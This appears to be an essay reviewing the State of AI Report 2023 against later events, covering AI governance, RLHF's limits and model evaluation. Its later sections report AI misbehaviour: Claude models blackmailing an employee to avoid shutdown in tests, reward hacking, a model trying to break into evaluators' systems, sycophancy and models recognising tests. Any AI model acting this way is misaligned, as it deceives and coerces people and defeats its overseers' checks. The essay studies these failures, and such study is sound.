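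In 2023 there was little evidence of serious harm from open models. Slide 146 gives the example of WormGPT, a tool for cybercriminals that was built on an old model and performed poorly. Keeping weights private also had problems. Meta first gave the original LLaMA only to approved researchers, and somebody soon leaked it. The effect of a release depends on what the model can do, so experience with the weak models of 2023 could not show whether it would be safe to publish one that gives real help with weapons. The politics has since moved towards openness. State of AI reports that Nvidia and Poolside released the weights of new models in the year to October 2026, and that major labs backed the campaign for open American models.

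### Governments before the summit

Slides 123 to 125 sort governments by their approach to regulating AI. Britain and India relied on existing law, the EU and China were writing new law, and the United States mixed voluntary commitments with state laws. China already had binding rules that required developers to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if a system could influence public opinion. These rules were mainly for controlling information, not preventing catastrophes.

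In July 2023 the White House secured commitments from seven AI companies. Their main weakness, as Benaich pointed out on slide 125, was that some involved third-party evaluation without specifying the evaluators, and a company "could theoretically ignore their findings". Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee the same month. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then proposed a licensing body for advanced AI, but Congress did not create one. Benaich was right that a federal AI law was unlikely any time soon.

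Britain put an initial £100 million into the Frontier AI Taskforce under Hogarth, the report's former co-author. Slide 123 calls it an apparent "world-first" and says that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the UK early access to their most advanced models. This was an innovation, because a government can't judge a risk that only the developer has measured. But access was voluntary, and Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not yet let the taskforce's successor test their forthcoming models. By November 2024 that successor and its American counterpart had published a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

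Slide 126 mentions three models for a global AI body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research, and CERN pools countries' money for physics. Benaich wrote that such proposals "remain confined to academic papers", but the next slide says that OpenAI had called for an IAEA for AI. Only the IPCC model has come close to being realised. Bengio chairs an international review, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel in 2025, but neither can inspect labs.

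### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government's announcements and papers give the following sequence:

- **7 June 2023:** Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.
- **24 August:** The government named the place, Bletchley Park, and the dates, 1 and 2 November.
- **4 September:** It published five objectives, among them a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and joint research on evaluating models.
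- **25 September:** An introductory paper focused the summit on misuse and loss of control.
- **26 October:** Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to succeed the taskforce, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".
- **27 October:** The government published a guide to good safety practice, alongside leading companies' own policies.

The first four came before the State of AI Report, which nevertheless gave the summit only one bullet point, on slide 126. The bullet point mentioned the month, the theme and the plan to involve "major democracies and China". It left out the objectives and the focus on loss of control, although much of the report's safety section is about loss of control.

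Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. They recognised the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to cooperate. The declaration created no obligations or enforcement body.

On the second day, a smaller group reached a more practical agreement. Ten countries and the EU agreed with leading AI companies that governments should have a role in testing frontier models before and after release. China did not join, and the companies still decided whether to release their models. The summit also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK's AI Safety Institute is still running, but in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

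At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Anthropic was among them, and its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. At the Paris summit in February 2025, attention shifted towards economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026.

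### The forecast of limited progress

Benaich predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments" over the following 12 months (slide 157). The State of AI Report 2024 graded this prediction correct because the Bletchley and Seoul commitments were still voluntary and high-level.

The grade is fair, but the forecast was easy to meet because it set no threshold for "limited". Binding measures did appear within the year. Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required American developers to report on their largest training runs and share safety test results, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Neither measure was global. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights is a harder case. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it the day it opened for signature in September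 2024. It binds countries that ratify it, though it provides for no inspections of frontier labs. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* defends the grade by saying that the summits produced "no binding global enforcement regime". That is a much higher bar for progress than the original forecast set, since considerable progress is possible without such a regime.

By December 2026, AI regulation differed by level of government. The EU's rules for the most powerful models, which require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Such laws leave companies to decide much of how they manage those risks. Anthropic, for example, handles its legal duties in separate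 documents, so the promises in its RSP remain voluntary. In December 2025, Trump ordered litigation and funding pressure against state AI laws.

International action was more limited. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The same month, Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Three years on, the forecast would still count as correct about global governance, but it would poorly describe the law that companies now face in Europe.

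### Self-regulation in 2026

Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of its risk reports in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, asks for a review. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic receive an almost unredacted copy and publish their view of the report's reasoning, including whether the company had good grounds for what it withheld from the public. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require a review, though it was already running trials of the process.

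The review reflects well on Anthropic's openness, since few companies give a critic access to unflattering evidence. But it reflects badly on the company's safeguards, because safety that depends on a model's limitations disappears as the model improves. METR also had no power to make Anthropic address this.

On 30 November Anthropic did slow down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describe a delay in release. The difference matters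 because a company that delays only the release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not treat a short pause as a disaster, which weakens the argument that competition makes any pause impossible. But a six-week pause is not a severe test, and Anthropic alone decides whether the results justify restarting. It is also trying a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to develop the next one, while its chief executive thinks the industry may need 60 to 90 days.

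Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the labs, and to limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was not a safe lab, and more than 100 protesters outside its offices called for a ban on AI systems building their successors. The protesters want to forbid that work and Amodei wants to slow it, but both want limits that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

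## The limits of human feedback and model tests

Safety promises mean little unless developers can steer a model's behaviour and measure the result. On slides 147 to 155, Benaich collected reasons to doubt that they could do either reliably.

### How RLHF works

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a dangerous text as readily as a helpful one. RLHF uses human feedback to push it towards answers that people prefer. The method is popular because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or to define "good" in code. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the survey that Benaich summarised on slide 149, describe three steps:

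1. People compare answers from the model, usually two at a time, and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before. Without the penalty, models often learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

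The usual formula for the second step is:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

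In training, developers start with raters' choices and look for scores that fit them. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one in 73% of comparisons. The reward model that fits best will score the wrong answer one point higher.

The third step makes the wrong answer more common. In the standard version, ideal training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(score difference ÷ penalty weight). If the original model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time and the weight is 0.5, the new rate is about 65%. A weight of 2 would limit the rate to about 29%, but would also limit the improvements the raters got right.

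### The "fundamental" problems

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. They list ten fundamental problems.

| Stage | Fundamental problems |
|---|---|
| Feedback | People judge difficult work badly; models can mislead them; good data is expensive; detailed feedback takes more effort than simple comparisons |
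| Reward model | A score captures one person's values poorly; a single score can't represent people who disagree; the model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; training against an imperfect score leads to reward hacking |
| Trained model | It can pursue the wrong goal in new situations even if every reward was correct; gaining power is useful for many goals, so the best strategy tends to include it |

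The feedback problems are hard to fix because RLHF rewards approval, and the quality of that approval depends on the rater's judgement. In one experiment, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose raters always value answer A at 1. They value answer B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits in the rest and value it at 0. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons.

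In a better-known example, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball. The hand instead learned to place itself between the ball and the human observer, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18*. Casper and colleagues count this kind of failure as tractable. A second camera would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball, but it wouldn't help a rater judge a proof that is too difficult for them to follow.

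Reward models are flawed partly because people disagree. Studies cited in the survey found agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters and researchers. Developers usually treat the disagreement as noise, so the reward model follows the majority's preference. Collecting more data would make the estimate of that preference more precise, but the model would still leave out the minority's.

"Fundamental" is a strong word for some of these problems, because developers using any training method have a limited budget and must decide whose values count. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between fundamental problems and others is not sharp, and that many of the problems are common to machine learning or to alignment in general. They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on RLHF alone, and recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways.

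Benaich's summary on slide 149 is mostly faithful, but it omits the problem that reward models can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. It also changes the claim about power-seeking. The survey says that *optimal* agents, meaning those that follow the best possible strategy, tend in theory to seek power. Benaich wrote that power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) "tend to emerge in RLHF-trained agents". The survey does give sycophancy as an example, but it adds that sycophancy also occurs in models without RLHF and that how far RLHF causes it is unclear.

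Users could also bypass safety training with suitably worded prompts.

### Better text and written principles

Slide 150 presents a way to bring human preferences into pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers scored the training text with a reward model and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. The language model learned from both kinds of text and learned to tell them apart. When people use the model, the developers supply the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

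Benaich reports that this produced less undesirable content than adding human feedback afterwards, though only in relatively small models. Google then applied it to a small part of PaLM 2's training data and reported a lower probability of harmful output. A model trained this way picks up less undesirable behavior that later training has to remove. But the labels come from a reward model, so any mistakes in its scores enter training earlier.

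Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method on slide 151, replaces most human ratings with written principles. In the first stage, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against the principles and revises it, and developers train the model on the revisions. In the second, a preference model chooses between the model's answers, and its choices guide reinforcement learning. Benaich suggested that explicit principles might leave less room for reward hacking. That is plausible for the first stage, but the second still rewards answers that an imperfect preference model favours. Casper and colleagues add that someone must first make sure the AI giving the feedback is aligned.

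By 2026 Anthropic was also using its principles, which it calls Claude's constitution, at an earlier stage of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a failure that Anthropic had found in fictional tests. In one test, Claude learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude models blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas in the test Claude had tools and could act on its own. This fits the survey's warning that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

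The team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. The underlying models predated the test's publication, so they can't have memorised the test.

Other experiments compared kinds of training examples. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a *user* facing a dilemma worked equally well with a small fraction of the data, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

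Training a model on situations close to the test could lower its test score without reducing its misconduct in other situations. This supports the warning by Shevlane and colleagues about developers who train models to pass the tests.

These results are encouraging, but 19% is still nearly one case in five. Later Claude models reached 0% on these tests with a wider set of changes, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. They also don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking if other parts of training encouraged it.

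### Supervising work that people can't check

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and rewarding only the answer reinforces that reasoning. Slide 153 describes OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used a reward model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. OpenAI trained the reward model on 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions and reached 78.2% accuracy on a representative subset of the MATH test.

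Mathematics suits this method because a step is usually either right or wrong and an expert can tell which. Software checking has since made it even more suitable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in which software checked every step. Few other subjects have software that can do this. Kutasov and colleagues write that AI labs have greatly expanded training that rewards outcomes, so the step-by-step approach has not replaced the older one.

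Written reasoning is also useful for supervising a model after training, as long as it shows what the model is doing. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The State of AI Report 2023 says on slide 152 that people who use an AI assistant to check another AI's work may need a second assistant to check the first. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, saw this as a recursive problem that could end with a model reward hacking in ways nobody can detect.

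Adding assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well miss the same errors.

An experiment on slide 154 avoids part of this problem by testing the assistant's claims against facts. OpenAI had GPT-4 explain what makes individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, respond to text. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's responses to new text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real responses. The predictions seemed to become less accurate as the models under study got larger, and large models are the ones people most need to understand.

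By 2026 researchers were asking whether AI could take over some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study in which models worked on a version of Leike's problem where a weaker model supervises a stronger one. But research also requires deciding which ideas are worth pursuing, and the evidence on whether models can do that is less encouraging.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other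 researchers. Almost all the models did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. And because the test measures agreement with people, it couldn't identify a model whose judgement was better than theirs. The results are still a reason not to hand this part of the work to AI yet, especially since some of the models that scored near chance were among the best at other tasks.

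### Why one model gets different scores

Benaich warned on slide 155 that a benchmark score depends on the software that runs the test. Two programs can word the same questions differently, show the model different numbers of worked examples, or use different rules to extract its answer.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) shows how much a test's format can affect a small model's score. The study put 2,365 science questions to small models in 32 configurations, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. Two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2-0.5B, had almost the same average accuracy, about 61%, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's score varied by 26 percentage points across configurations and Qwen2-0.5B's by only 8. A test in only one configuration could therefore have ranked either model well ahead. The scores of two somewhat larger models varied by only 2 and 4 points.

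Stronger models' test scores can still depend on the program used to run them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with a standard program that let it keep only its own notes between moves, but reached 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard program treats all companies' models alike, while the other shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it. The higher score matters more in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal would use whichever program worked best.

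Companies also choose how to measure the results they advertise. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed five figures within hours of Astra's launch. The model's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2%, and its predecessor's went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The predecessor's rate had been about three times Astra's and was now nearly five times, although neither model had changed. OpenAI said the new figures were its best estimate of performance, which may be true, but readers of the announcement could not tell which version to believe.

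Even a model with a stable average score can be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants. Much of this gap is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would succeed four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The gap still matters because an agent that carries out thousands of steps has many chances to fail, and a high score on single questions is a poor guide to how often it will.

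### Models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use one model to grade another. Slide 155 cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with one another, which made it a useful substitute for human raters of chatbot answers. But if people prefer a confident wrong answer, a model that matches their preferences will also rate it higher. The near-chance results in TASTE suggest that agreement on chatbot answers doesn't extend to harder judgements.

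Models may also favour their own answers. According to the same slide, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. These figures suggest bias but don't prove it, because a model might prefer a style that it also happens to write in. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which Benaich noted is difficult.

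Kutasov and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used the preference model from Claude's own RLHF training to select good examples. The results were worse than with a language model prompted to look for misconduct. They think the preference model, like Claude, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in those situations. A model used to grade another will tend to miss any flaws the two share.

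### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Tests in 2023 mostly measured what a model could do when it tried to answer, but by 2026 testers also had to consider whether it was trying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models cheating in its evaluations, and regards the rates it detected as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. In one cyber test, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the episode resembles the Hugging Face attack, which also began with impossible tasks.

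Cheating of this kind is reward hacking, and a model that gets away with it looks more capable than it is.

A model that recognises a test can instead look safer than it is, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for AI companies, thinks this could increase the risk of people losing control of the most powerful systems. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning, so it may have suspected a test even more often than it mentioned one. According to Transformer, Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra less useful.

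OpenAI made a similar concession six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should take the findings on test awareness into account.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still act exactly as it would otherwise. The suspicion mainly weakens good results, because testers can't be sure why the model behaved well. If it commits sabotage, they have still learned something worrying.

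One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell the simulation from real use, which gives some idea of how far to trust the results.

Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Testers could then look for internal signs that the model may have recognised a test, even if its answers don't show this. They could also alter its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Companies would have to give them much deeper access than ordinary customers get.
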